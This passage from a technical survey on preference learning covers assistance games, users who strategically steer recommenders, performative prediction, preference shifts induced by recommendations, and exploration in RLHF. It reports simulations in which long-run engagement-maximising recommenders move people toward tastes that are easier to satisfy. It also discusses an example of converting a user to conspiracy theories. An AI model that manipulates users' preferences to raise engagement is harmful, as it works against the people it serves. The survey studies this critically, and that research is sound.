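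In a simulated grid game with 25 possible rewards, beginners were more informative than experts when people chose carelessly (β = 2), and less informative when they chose carefully (β = 10). With β = 2, an observer that mistook a beginner for an expert still gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4% after 181 attempts. Mistaking an expert for a beginner was about as bad. Getting the details of a beginner's learning rule wrong usually did less harm. For one type of beginner, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of learning rules it might assume.

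Researchers often let people practise a task before recording their behaviour. This helps methods that assume expertise, but it may leave out some of the most useful data for methods that model how people learn.

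## People who act to inform or steer the learner

Someone who knows her own taste may still choose a film that isn't her favourite, because she knows the service will learn from her choice. She may play a documentary to get more documentaries, or skip a comedy she would enjoy so that comedies don't fill her page. In the human models so far, a choice depends on its value to the person but not on what she wants the learner to conclude from it.

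### Teaching by example

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the cooperative version of this situation, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a learner act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore benefit when the learner finds out what she wants, which gives her a reason to teach the learner.

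In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She knows θ, while the learner initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She first makes two items by hand. The learner watches, then makes either 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The table shows what happens if the learner reads her literally, meaning that it assumes she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment:

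| She makes | Worth to her | Learner's estimate of θ | Learner makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 (average of 0 to 0.5) | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | Exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 (average of 0.5 to 1) | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she ignores the learner, her best choice is to make two staples. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02 now but gains her 4.10 later. Making one of each is best for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), but the literal learner assumes that only a person with a θ of exactly 0.5 would do it.

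The learner makes the right products here even though it is wrong about her reward, but its mistake could matter in a later task. If it had to choose between 100 staples and 100 paperclips, it would be certain that she didn't care which. A learner that expected her to teach would also estimate θ at 0.5, but it would know that the true value could be a little higher or lower, so it would have a reason to ask her.

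Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot across a grid, with 500 different reward functions. People who maximised their reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. People who taught visited several good areas, and the robot made significantly better decisions afterwards. These simulated teachers knew how the robot would interpret them. Some evidence also comes from real people. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes research in which inverse reinforcement learning benefited from demonstrations by people deliberately showing a task instead of just doing it.

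### When she cannot correct the learner

A literal learner can also leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a learner take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. A tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while a low shape needs both at the side. She wants the low shape, but suppose the learner initially gives it a probability of only 20%.

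She puts a block at the side. The literal learner assumes that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The learner still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, it would have completed the tall shape as well. Neither placement gets her the right shape whenever the initial probability is below one third. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes mistakes.

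A learner that expects a person to teach it also considers what she could have done instead. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top. A block at the side therefore suggests that she wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of problems, this reasoning reveals the person's goal after one action.

But it can also mislead the learner if she isn't trying to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested such mismatches in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot had to prepare the recipe she wanted. The table gives their success rates when the robot was right about whether she made random errors:

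| Simulated person | Robot expects teaching | Robot reads her literally |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, sometimes errs | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, never errs | 74% | 70% |
| Doesn't teach, sometimes errs | 41% | 48% |

In this task, it mattered more whether the person taught than whether the robot expected her to.

### Helping without learning the reward

In these examples, the person can work out in advance how the learner will respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and a learner can learn to cooperate over T rounds. In each round the person has a preference θ_t, such as her mood that evening, and takes an action, such as pressing one of several buttons. The learner, which sees the button she pressed but not her mood, responds, for instance by playing a film.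 Both then receive the same reward r_t, which the learner observes.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Her policy π_H gives an action for each preference, and the learner's policy π_A gives a response to each action. For a number α between 0 and 1, assistance regret is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

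With α = 1 this is ordinary regret, except that the benchmark improves the behaviour of both the person and the learner. A learner can therefore have high assistance regret even if it responds perfectly to a person who signals badly.

The best pair is hard to find because there are so many. With ten moods, five buttons and ten films, there are nearly a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both sides that make average regret approach zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the two sides eventually average at least about 0.57.

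The factor comes from diminishing returns. Each button plays one film and she presses whichever suits her mood, so another good film adds less if the others already suit most moods. In problems of this kind, efficient algorithms can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e of the best possible result. Doing better would mean efficiently finding, for example, five films that together suit nearly as many moods as possible, and Feige had already shown that beating 1 − 1/e on such problems is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore prove that no efficient learning algorithm can achieve a higher factor, however much data it has, unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

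In the first method, the person plans for both sides and rarely changes the plan. The learner learns by trial and error which response to each button earns the most, and adapts when she changes the plan. Regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). In the second method, the two agree on a code beforehand, and she uses it to encode each new plan in a sequence of actions. This reduces regret to roughly √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the average regret after a million rounds is about 0.03 with the first method and 0.001 with the second.

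The learner in the first method can achieve low regret without recovering the reward function. It needs to know only its own possible actions, her actions and the rewards it receives, and it never estimates her preferences. If the same film is best when she is sad and when she is tired, she can press the same button in both moods, and the learner can pick that film without knowing which mood she is in.

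Most services do not meet the conditions these guarantees require. The learner must observe the reward, unlike in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, and the person must follow her part of the algorithm. Her preferences may change from round to round, but the changes must not depend on what she and the learner did earlier.

Without this last condition, regret can be linear. Suppose there are three moods and two buttons, and the reward is 1 if the learner correctly names the person's mood and 0 otherwise. The best fixed pair of policies ignores the rarest mood and is right at least two thirds of the time. But the person and the learner choose their policies independently in each round, and the paper proves that there is then always some mood they get right at most half the time. If each round brings such a mood, they lose at least one sixth of a point per round on average. With five moods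 and four buttons, the argument rules out even the weaker guarantee, because 0.63 × 4/5 is slightly more than one half.

This is a worst case in which her mood always becomes the hardest one to communicate. Recommendations that change people's tastes don't necessarily have this effect, but the guarantees no longer apply to them.

### Clicks that shape the feed

Users of a recommender often care more about getting a good feed than about giving the system accurate data. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) distinguishes naive users, who respond to each recommendation as if it were the only one, from strategic users, who consider how their response will affect later recommendations.

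In their example, a user enjoys 80% of horror films and 20% of comedies. The platform recognises only three types of user: those who click on horror, comedy, or both. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the platform assigns her to the third type and fills half her feed with comedies, so she enjoys 50% of what she sees. If she ignores all comedies, her feed becomes 99% horror and she enjoys about 79% of it. The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks and she clicks more often.

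However, the platform's data is now misleading, because her clicks match those of someone who enjoys 80% of horror films and no comedies. If the platform considered adding a separate comedy page, it would predict no clicks from her, although she would enjoy a fifth of the films there.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even if the platform's model can describe almost any pattern of clicks, and even if the new algorithm is almost the same as the old one. A small change in the algorithm can change which strategy is best for the user, and her clicks may then change completely. This doesn't happen with naive users. A more detailed model of users can also leave the platform worse off. If the platform adds a fourth type that matches her clicks better but gets a worse feed, her old strategy stops working, and the one she adopts instead may be worse for the platform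 as well.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show how this can affect minorities. In their model, a service watches what new users consume and then decides what to recommend. Suppose a minority user enjoys 90% of hits and 90% of documentaries, while the majority never enjoys documentaries. The service shows each new user one hit and one documentary. Anyone who clicks only on the hit gets majority content from then on, which the minority user never enjoys. Everyone else gets documentaries.

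If she clicks sincerely, there is a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance that she clicks only on the hit. Skipping the hit removes this risk, but she gives up a 90% chance of enjoying it. If she has to decide before she sees the documentary, skipping is worthwhile if she expects to watch more than about 11 recommended films later. The service will then infer that documentary lovers dislike hits.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, a user who exaggerates never benefits the rest of their group and may harm it. The more people exaggerate, the more extreme the group looks, and the more easily the service mistakes a member who clicks sincerely for someone from the majority.

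The service in this model has the same objective as its users, so the distortion doesn't come from a conflict of interest. By contrast, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that, in their versions of the assistance game, a person has no incentive to lie to a learner that shares her objective. The results plausibly differ because users in Haupt and colleagues' model can communicate only by watching or skipping, and the service takes this behaviour at face value.

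Steering can also help a minority. According to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a recommender that explores little and simplifies its data may discard minority tastes entirely while learning the majority's perfectly. The paper studies when users can prevent this by acting together.

### Do people really do this?

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Nearly 60% said they acted to influence their feed. One respondent pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't like, to get away from darker content.

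Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested actual behaviour with a custom music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in recommendations.

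At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one group the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, told another it would rely more on listening time, and gave a third no information.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. Promising people recommendations added, per person, 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3.0 skips within a song's first five seconds. It also increased their use of controls such as pause and rewind. The instructions never mentioned those controls, so it is less likely that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

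The experiment shows that people's behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm. It doesn't show that they misrepresented their taste, because it counted likes and dislikes without checking whether the ratings were sincere. Some people may simply have started pressing the like button for songs they really loved. In a survey afterwards, though, nearly half said they acted strategically on the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it.

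### Telling sincere clicks from strategic ones

Suppose a service uses only one algorithm, and users' beliefs about the algorithm and about how long they will use the service never change. Then the service cannot tell a strategic user from a sincere one who happens to like exactly what she clicks on, however many clicks it collects under those conditions.

The design of the music experiment suggests how to tell strategic users from sincere ones. A strategic user's response to a film can depend on how she thinks the algorithm works and on whether she expects further recommendations, while a sincere user's response depends on neither. If the service promised that clicks on comedies would not affect the feed, the horror fan would start clicking on a fifth of them, while someone who really disliked comedies would still click on none.

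This test works only if users believe the promise, and a change in behaviour can have other causes. When Haupt and colleagues asked about a private mode for TikTok, 9 of the 100 respondents said they would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, but another 10 said they would watch things they currently avoid, for instance out of embarrassment. Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove sincerity either, since people may keep steering out of habit.

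Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback such as likes, because users can give it without watching or skipping anything. But the TikTok user who liked animal videos insincerely was giving explicit feedback. Her likes are good evidence of what she wants in her feed, but not of whether she enjoyed the videos.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry would instead remove users' reason to steer by offering them a choice of algorithms or a separate way to give feedback. If the horror fan could set the share of comedies in her feed directly, she could click on the comedies she enjoys without getting more of them, and her clicks would reveal both her tastes. Ignoring some clicks, as in the private mode, also removes the reason to steer, but Haupt and colleagues point out that the service then has less evidence, so its recommendations may get worse.

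## Predictions that change responses and preferences

The people in the last section changed their clicks on purpose, but a prediction can also change behaviour when nobody intends it to. If a service predicts that someone will love a series, it puts the series at the top of her home page, and she may watch more of it as a result. Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because an app predicted it would be the fastest. Ratings that move towards a displayed score are another example.

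In these examples, people's responses change while their preferences may stay the same. Recommendations can also change the preferences themselves, which is harder to detect and raises the question of which preferences the service should try to satisfy.

### Two effects in one slope

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse a causal model with two paths. A person's features x, such as her viewing history, affect her response directly. They also determine the service's prediction p, which affects her response as well. The service wants to know

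$$M(x,p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(P = p)\,\right]$$

This is the average response Y that people with features x would have if the service gave them the prediction p, regardless of what it would normally predict for them. With this function, the service could work out how people would respond to a new predictor before using it.

Suppose x measures how well a series matches a person's viewing history. The service predicts that she will watch 0.5x episodes, and the higher its prediction, the more prominently it displays the series. On average she watches ax + bp episodes, where a is the direct effect of the match and b is the performative effect. Since p = 0.5x, the service observes a slope of a + 0.5b. If people watch 0.9x episodes, infinitely many pairs of a and b fit, including these:

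| Direct effect a | Performative effect b | Episodes if the service predicts 0.5x | Episodes if it predicts 0.8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90x | 0.90x |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90x | 1.05x |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90x | 1.20x |

More data would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but would not rule out any of these pairs. The same problem arises when the relationship is not linear. A deterministic predictor gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, so the data contain only one prediction for each x. Another function that ignores p can therefore match the true function M on every combination of features and prediction in the data. For each x, it gives the average response to the prediction that people with those features received. If predictions affect responses, this function is wrong about some other combinations, but the service never observes those, so even unlimited data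 cannot show which function is true.

In the linear case, a second predictor can determine both a and b. Suppose the service switches to predicting 0.8x, and people then watch 1.05x episodes. This gives a + 0.5b = 0.9 and a + 0.8b = 1.05. Subtracting gives 0.3b = 0.15, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.65. This assumes that a and b stayed the same during the switch. If a new season had made the series more popular, the results would fit equally well with b = 0 and an increase in a from 0.9 to 1.05. The service can rule this out by using both predictors at the same time on randomly chosen groups.

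If the service ignores the performative effect, its errors grow as its new predictions move further from the old ones. Under the old predictor, someone with x = 10 got a prediction of 5 and watched 9 episodes. Under the new one, she gets a prediction of 8 and watches 10.5, so a service that still expects 9 is off by 1.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that for squared error and a linear performative effect, the extra error is b² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

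### Three ways to separate the effects

The most direct solution is to randomise predictions. Suppose each person with x = 10 gets a prediction of 4 or 6, decided by a coin toss, instead of 5. If b is 0.5, those who get 6 watch one more episode on average. This works whatever shape the two effects have, but only for predictions that people with those features had some chance of getting. The service can't learn what a prediction of 8 would do from predictions of 4 and 6 unless it assumes the effect is linear. Randomising also makes some recommendations worse, and in other fields it may be unacceptable. A bank, for example, can't easily assign interest rates at random to see who defaults.

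A deterministic predictor can be enough if it is more complicated than the direct effect, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call overparameterisation. Suppose the service predicts 0.5x + 0.1x² episodes, and knows that the direct effect is a straight line and the performative effect is proportional to the prediction. People then watch

$$0.65x + 0.5\,(0.5x + 0.1x^2) = 0.9x + 0.05x^2$$

The x² term must come from the prediction's effect, so b = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and a = 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Modern predictors are often complex enough to separate the two effects this way, but the service also has to know that the direct effect is simpler. If the direct effect could also include an x² term, then 0.9x + 0.05x² with b = 0 would fit the data just as well. A predictor that has learned people's behaviour accurately may also have much the same shape as the direct effect, which makes the two effects harder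 to separate.

The third solution uses predictions that take only a few values. Suppose the service puts a "recommended" badge on a series if its match score is at least 50. People with scores of 49.9 and 50.1 are almost the same, but only the second group sees the badge. If 40% of people just below the threshold start the series and 46% of people just above it do, the badge adds six percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if the response would change smoothly around the threshold without the badge. To apply the six points to people with scores of 20 or 90, the service must also assume that the badge adds the same amount at every score.

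In all three cases, the service has to log its predictions, because people's features and responses alone don't show which predictions they were responding to. But logging isn't enough when the data can't separate the effects of the predictions from those of the features. In a simulation based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a deterministic linear predictor and gave its predictions to a second model as an extra input. The second model attributed the whole outcome to the predictions. When the researchers changed the predictor, the second model did worse than a model that had never seen the predictions. If they first added noise to the original predictions, made them more complex or rounded them, the extra input removed the additional error.

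Before estimating a performative effect, a service may want to know whether there is one. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions at random and test whether the outcomes differ. If the chances of a response are α₀ and α₁, and m is the average of the two, the number of people they need in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

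$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2m(1 - m)}{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2}$$

For the badge, with 40% and 46%, this is about 520 people per group. For an effect of one percentage point, it is about 18,500. These figures are minimums, because with N people per group the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. The method also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a badge attracts some people and puts off equally many others, the two averages will be the same and the test will detect no effect.

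### When retraining stops changing the predictor

Suppose the service retrains its predictor on the latest responses, without allowing for the performative effect. It starts by predicting 0.5x and observes 0.9x, so it predicts 0.9x next. People then watch 0.65x + 0.5 × 0.9x = 1.1x episodes. In later rounds they watch 1.2x and then 1.25x, and the predictions converge to 1.3x. The predictor is then performatively stable, meaning that people watch as much as it predicts and further retraining doesn't change it.

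The stable predictor is accurate, but if the service treats 1.3 as the direct effect of the match, it overestimates that effect by a factor of two. Its latest data fit every pair with a + 1.3b = 1.3, including a = 0 and b = 1, which would mean that the match doesn't matter and people simply watch as much as the service predicts. Like the service that always put the same film on top, this one gets no data that contradict its model. The earlier rounds were more informative because the predictor kept changing. If the service kept those records and people's behaviour didn't change for other reasons, it could calculate a and b from any two of those rounds.

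Retraining leads to a stable predictor here because b is below 1. If b were 1.2, each round would raise the predictions further. In some problems, no prediction can be right once people know it. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% therefore guarantees few cases, and any other forecast guarantees many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting cases separately with and without distancing, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the decision to introduce distancing. Similarly, a film service could make separate predictions for a series in the top position and lower down.

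Accuracy on current users may also be a poor guide to accuracy on future ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies an app whose predictions influence both its existing users and everyone who might join. In the worst case, existing users do what the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look accurate in the app's own data but are wrong for the wider population. The paper proves bounds on the resulting error and finds a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it. Surprisingly, it also finds that retraining on data distorted by earlier predictions can improve these bounds.

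### Preferences that follow the recommendations

In the series example, the direct effect a never changes. If watching a series also makes someone like such series more, then a depends on what the service has shown her. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a service that predicts the chance that a person will like each video. Her real chance of liking a video is always further from 50% than the prediction. With a medium level of sensitivity, if the service predicts 62%, her real chance is about 79%. When the service raises its prediction, her real chance rises too. For videos she is more likely to dislike than like, both move towards zero.

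Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the videos vary enough, this process has only one fixed point, where the service expects her to like every video with a probability of exactly 50%. Any small departure from that point grows, so retraining never settles. In simulations, even a type of video that made up 0.1% of the catalogue took up a growing share of the recommendations to people who were inclined to like it. But the amplification largely follows from the assumption that people's preferences are always more extreme than the service's estimate, and the theorem doesn't show that they are.

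The researchers also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook with 37,000 users in each of two groups. Borderline nudity had made up an average of more than 25% of the videos these users saw over a week. For one group, Facebook cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the recommendations had included more of this content than people wanted. It doesn't show whether the earlier recommendations had changed their preferences, because the result would be the same if the service had misjudged fixed preferences from the start.

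Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's taste and each film as directions in a space of features. Her liking for a film is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it runs from −1 to 1. After she watches film q, her taste u changes to

$$u_{t+1} \propto u_t + \eta\,(u_t \cdot q)\,q$$

where η sets the size of the change. Her taste moves towards films she likes and away from films she dislikes. Suppose η is 0.1 and the service keeps recommending films with the same features, which she barely likes at first, at 0.1. After 25 films her liking has risen to about 0.74, and after 50 it is above 0.99. Compared with a perfect score of 1 in every round, the service loses about 18 points in total, however long it runs.

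So the service can achieve almost perfect results while learning very little about the person. It only has to find a type of film with a starting value above zero, because recommending that type then raises its value. If the service gives each person the film closest to their tastes from a small catalogue, people who started with different tastes end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. A researcher who saw only the later data would conclude that the service had discovered what these people wanted.

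A service can keep people's tastes close to where they started by recommending a random mixture of films. If someone's taste lies halfway between comedies and thrillers, showing her each genre half the time makes the two pulls cancel out on average. Always recommending the film closest to her taste would keep moving her taste towards that film. Dean and Morgenstern prove that such mixtures keep preferences close to their starting point if the catalogue is varied enough and people become less easily influenced over time.

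To design the mixture, the service has to know her initial taste, but its attempts to measure that taste change it. In this model, the service can still work backwards from exact ratings to distinguish her initial taste from all others close to it, provided that the recommended films cover every direction in the feature space and the service knows the rule by which tastes change. Dean and Morgenstern leave open how to do this with noisy ratings. The service would also find it hard to know whether the rule is right. If she rates a film 0.50 and then 0.54 when she watches it again, the rule implies that η is 0.1, but the rise could also come from the displayed score or from her finding out more about a taste she already had.

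Other models imply that the effect wears off. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) represents a person's opinion as a number from −1 to 1. Each time she clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest one and the content she has just seen. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, if she starts at −1 and clicks on every recommendation, all at +1, her opinion ends up at about −0.14. If she gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1. She can also keep it within a chosen distance of −1 by clicking less whenever it has drifted too far. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), which adds a social network, this adaptive strategy still limits the expected drift better than a fixed rate of clicking if everyone else remains passive. A service that interpreted her fewer clicks as dislike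 would be wrong, because she is clicking less to protect her opinions.

To test these models, a service could stop recommending certain content to a random group of users. Their preferences should drift back according to Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, but stay where they are according to Dean and Morgenstern.

### Estimating shifts before they happen

Ideally, a service would know how a new recommender is going to change people's preferences before it uses the recommender on them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from past data:

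1. Train a model to estimate a person's current preferences from the lists she has seen and her choices from them. Its estimates should predict her next choice through a known human model, here the softmax rule.
2. Use the new recommender to produce her next list, and use the model to simulate her choice.
3. Add the simulated choice to her history, estimate her preferences again and repeat.

The past data have to come from varied recommenders. If a single deterministic recommender had produced them all, users with the same history would all have seen the same list, and the service could not separate the effect of the list from the effect of the history. The deterministic predictor has the same problem.

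Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, since they needed to know the true preferences. They compared a recommender that maximised only the next response with one that maximised engagement over the long run. They also trained a long-run recommender that received extra credit for choices that would suit the person's initial preferences and her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the average value of what people chose, when the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with full knowledge of how preferences changed:

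| Preferences used to judge the choices | Next response only | Long run | Long run with extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by people's initial preferences. The simulation was designed to make people with certain tastes more predictable, which guaranteed that shifting people's tastes could increase engagement. The result therefore doesn't show how often real services do this.

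The same long-run recommender looked much less harmful when judged with the model learned from past data. It scored 2.05 instead of −1.09 by natural preferences, and 1.28 instead of −0.08 by initial preferences. The recommender with the extra credit still had the better total score, so the estimates were good enough to choose between the two recommenders, but not to predict how much harm the worse one would do.

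### Whose preferences count

Better estimates would answer the empirical question of how recommendations change preferences. They would not show which preferences a service should satisfy. Suppose a service knows that someone currently gets a value of 6 from a month of documentaries and 5 from a month of thrillers. If it shows her documentaries, her preferences will stay the same. After a month of thrillers, she will value thrillers at 9 and documentaries at 3. Without the service, she would have come to value documentaries at 8 and thrillers at 4 after the first month. Over a year, the two plans have these total values:

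| Preferences that count | Documentaries all year | Thrillers all year |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 72 | 60 |
| The ones she has at the time | 72 | 104 |
| The ones she ends up with | 72 | 108 |
| The ones she would have had without the service | 94 | 49 |

The service has complete information about her preferences and how they change, but it still can't determine which plan is better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The paper compares eight possible standards for judging policies and finds that each either can reward influence the person may not want or can rule out nearly everything useful.

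Satisfying a person's initial preferences can trap her in ones she would have outgrown. It can even lead the service to change her preferences, though it seems to remove any reason to do so. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it after he comes to hate it.

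Judging each moment by the preferences people have at the time respects how they experience it. But in another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, though he would love them if he became a believer. Showing him one loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in every later round, so over more than two rounds the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Judging by the preferences he ends up with can be worse still, because it ignores his initial objection. The argument for using those final preferences is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight.

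These two standards also require the service to compare how much a person's earlier and later selves enjoy things, but choices reveal only differences within one set of preferences. Suppose that after a month of thrillers, the person in the table values thrillers at 5 and documentaries at −1, instead of 9 and 3. The gap is still 6, so under the softmax rule she makes the same choices. But the thriller plan is now worth only 60 by her preferences at the time or at the end, so documentaries win by every standard. Judging both plans by her initial preferences avoids this problem because it uses only one set of preferences.

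Another option is to judge a service by the preferences its user would have had without it, which leaves room for her to change. However, nobody observes those preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations as a substitute, but these are still recommendations, so they may influence her too. A service that accepts this standard also can't aim to help people develop further than they would have without it, although someone may want that from a teacher or a therapist.

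The choice remains even if a service plans less far ahead. A service that considers only the next response can't plan to convert Bob over several rounds, but it may show clickbait that gets a click now and makes people trust the service less later. A service that plans further ahead can take this loss of trust into account, but it has more opportunities to influence people.

The most cautious standard in the 2024 paper allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences she could come to have. This permits influence that all her possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case it permits only doing nothing, since his two possible selves disagree about everything else. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can represent influence most people would approve of. Bob could be someone who dislikes opera until he has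 heard enough of it, and then loves it. His preferences, and the way they change, would be the same in both stories.

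## Preference data generated by the language model being trained

When a company trains a chatbot on people's judgements, the chatbot often writes the answers that people judge. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward from comparisons of answers and trains the language model to write answers with a high reward. Early versions collected all the comparisons before training, using the starting model's answers. Later versions collect new comparisons during training, so the data depend on what the learner has already inferred.

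### The training loop

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, divide each round of the loop into three steps:

1. The developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to all the comparisons so far.
2. They update the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
3. The updated model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Their choices join the data for the next round.

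In many experiments, another AI model stands in for the people in step 3. The reward model usually assumes that choices follow the softmax rule for two options, which this field calls the Bradley–Terry model. In step 2, a penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy writes answer y with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

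With λ = 0.1, if an answer's reward is 1 higher than its rival's, the odds of the language model giving that answer rather than the rival are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, reverses this formula to calculate rewards from the language model's own probabilities, so it can fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

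### When the model almost never writes the better answer

Many systems rely on the randomness of the model's answers for variety, an approach called passive exploration. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail for a very long time. In their example, a prompt has two answers, worth 1 and 0.5, and the starting model writes the better one with probability p = e^(−1/(8λ)). In each round, the current model writes two answers independently, and someone compares them.

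If both are the worse answer, the comparison reveals nothing about the better one. DPO then has no reason to change the model, so the next pair comes from the same probabilities. The chance that the better answer is missing from the first T pairs is (1 − p)^(2T), which is still about 37% when

$$T = \frac{1}{2p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\lambda)}$$

With λ = 0.01, p is about one in 268,000 and T is about 134,000 rounds. With λ = 0.005, T is 36 billion rounds. In both cases the best policy would write the better answer practically every time, so the penalty is not what limits the model. A weaker penalty lets the best policy rely on answers that the starting model writes more rarely, and the example uses a very rare one.

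A decoy can stop a greedy learner from ever trying the better option again, whereas this model will eventually write the better answer. Coverage strictly holds because that answer always has a positive probability, but the probability is too small to be useful in practice.

### How better answers produce better data

The loop can also improve its own data. If the first comparisons make the model write the better answer more often, later pairs contain it more often and are more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this happens when each round collects enough comparisons.

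Suppose the starting model writes the better of two answers 0.1% of the time, people prefer that answer in 67% of comparisons, and the best policy with λ = 0.1 would write it 50% of the time. Each round collects 10,000 pairs and updates the model from those pairs alone. Suppose also that the learner is unlucky, and every estimate of the reward gap is one standard error too low:

| Round | Chance of the better answer | Pairs containing both answers | Chance after the update |
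|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 170 | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | 2,800 | 40% |
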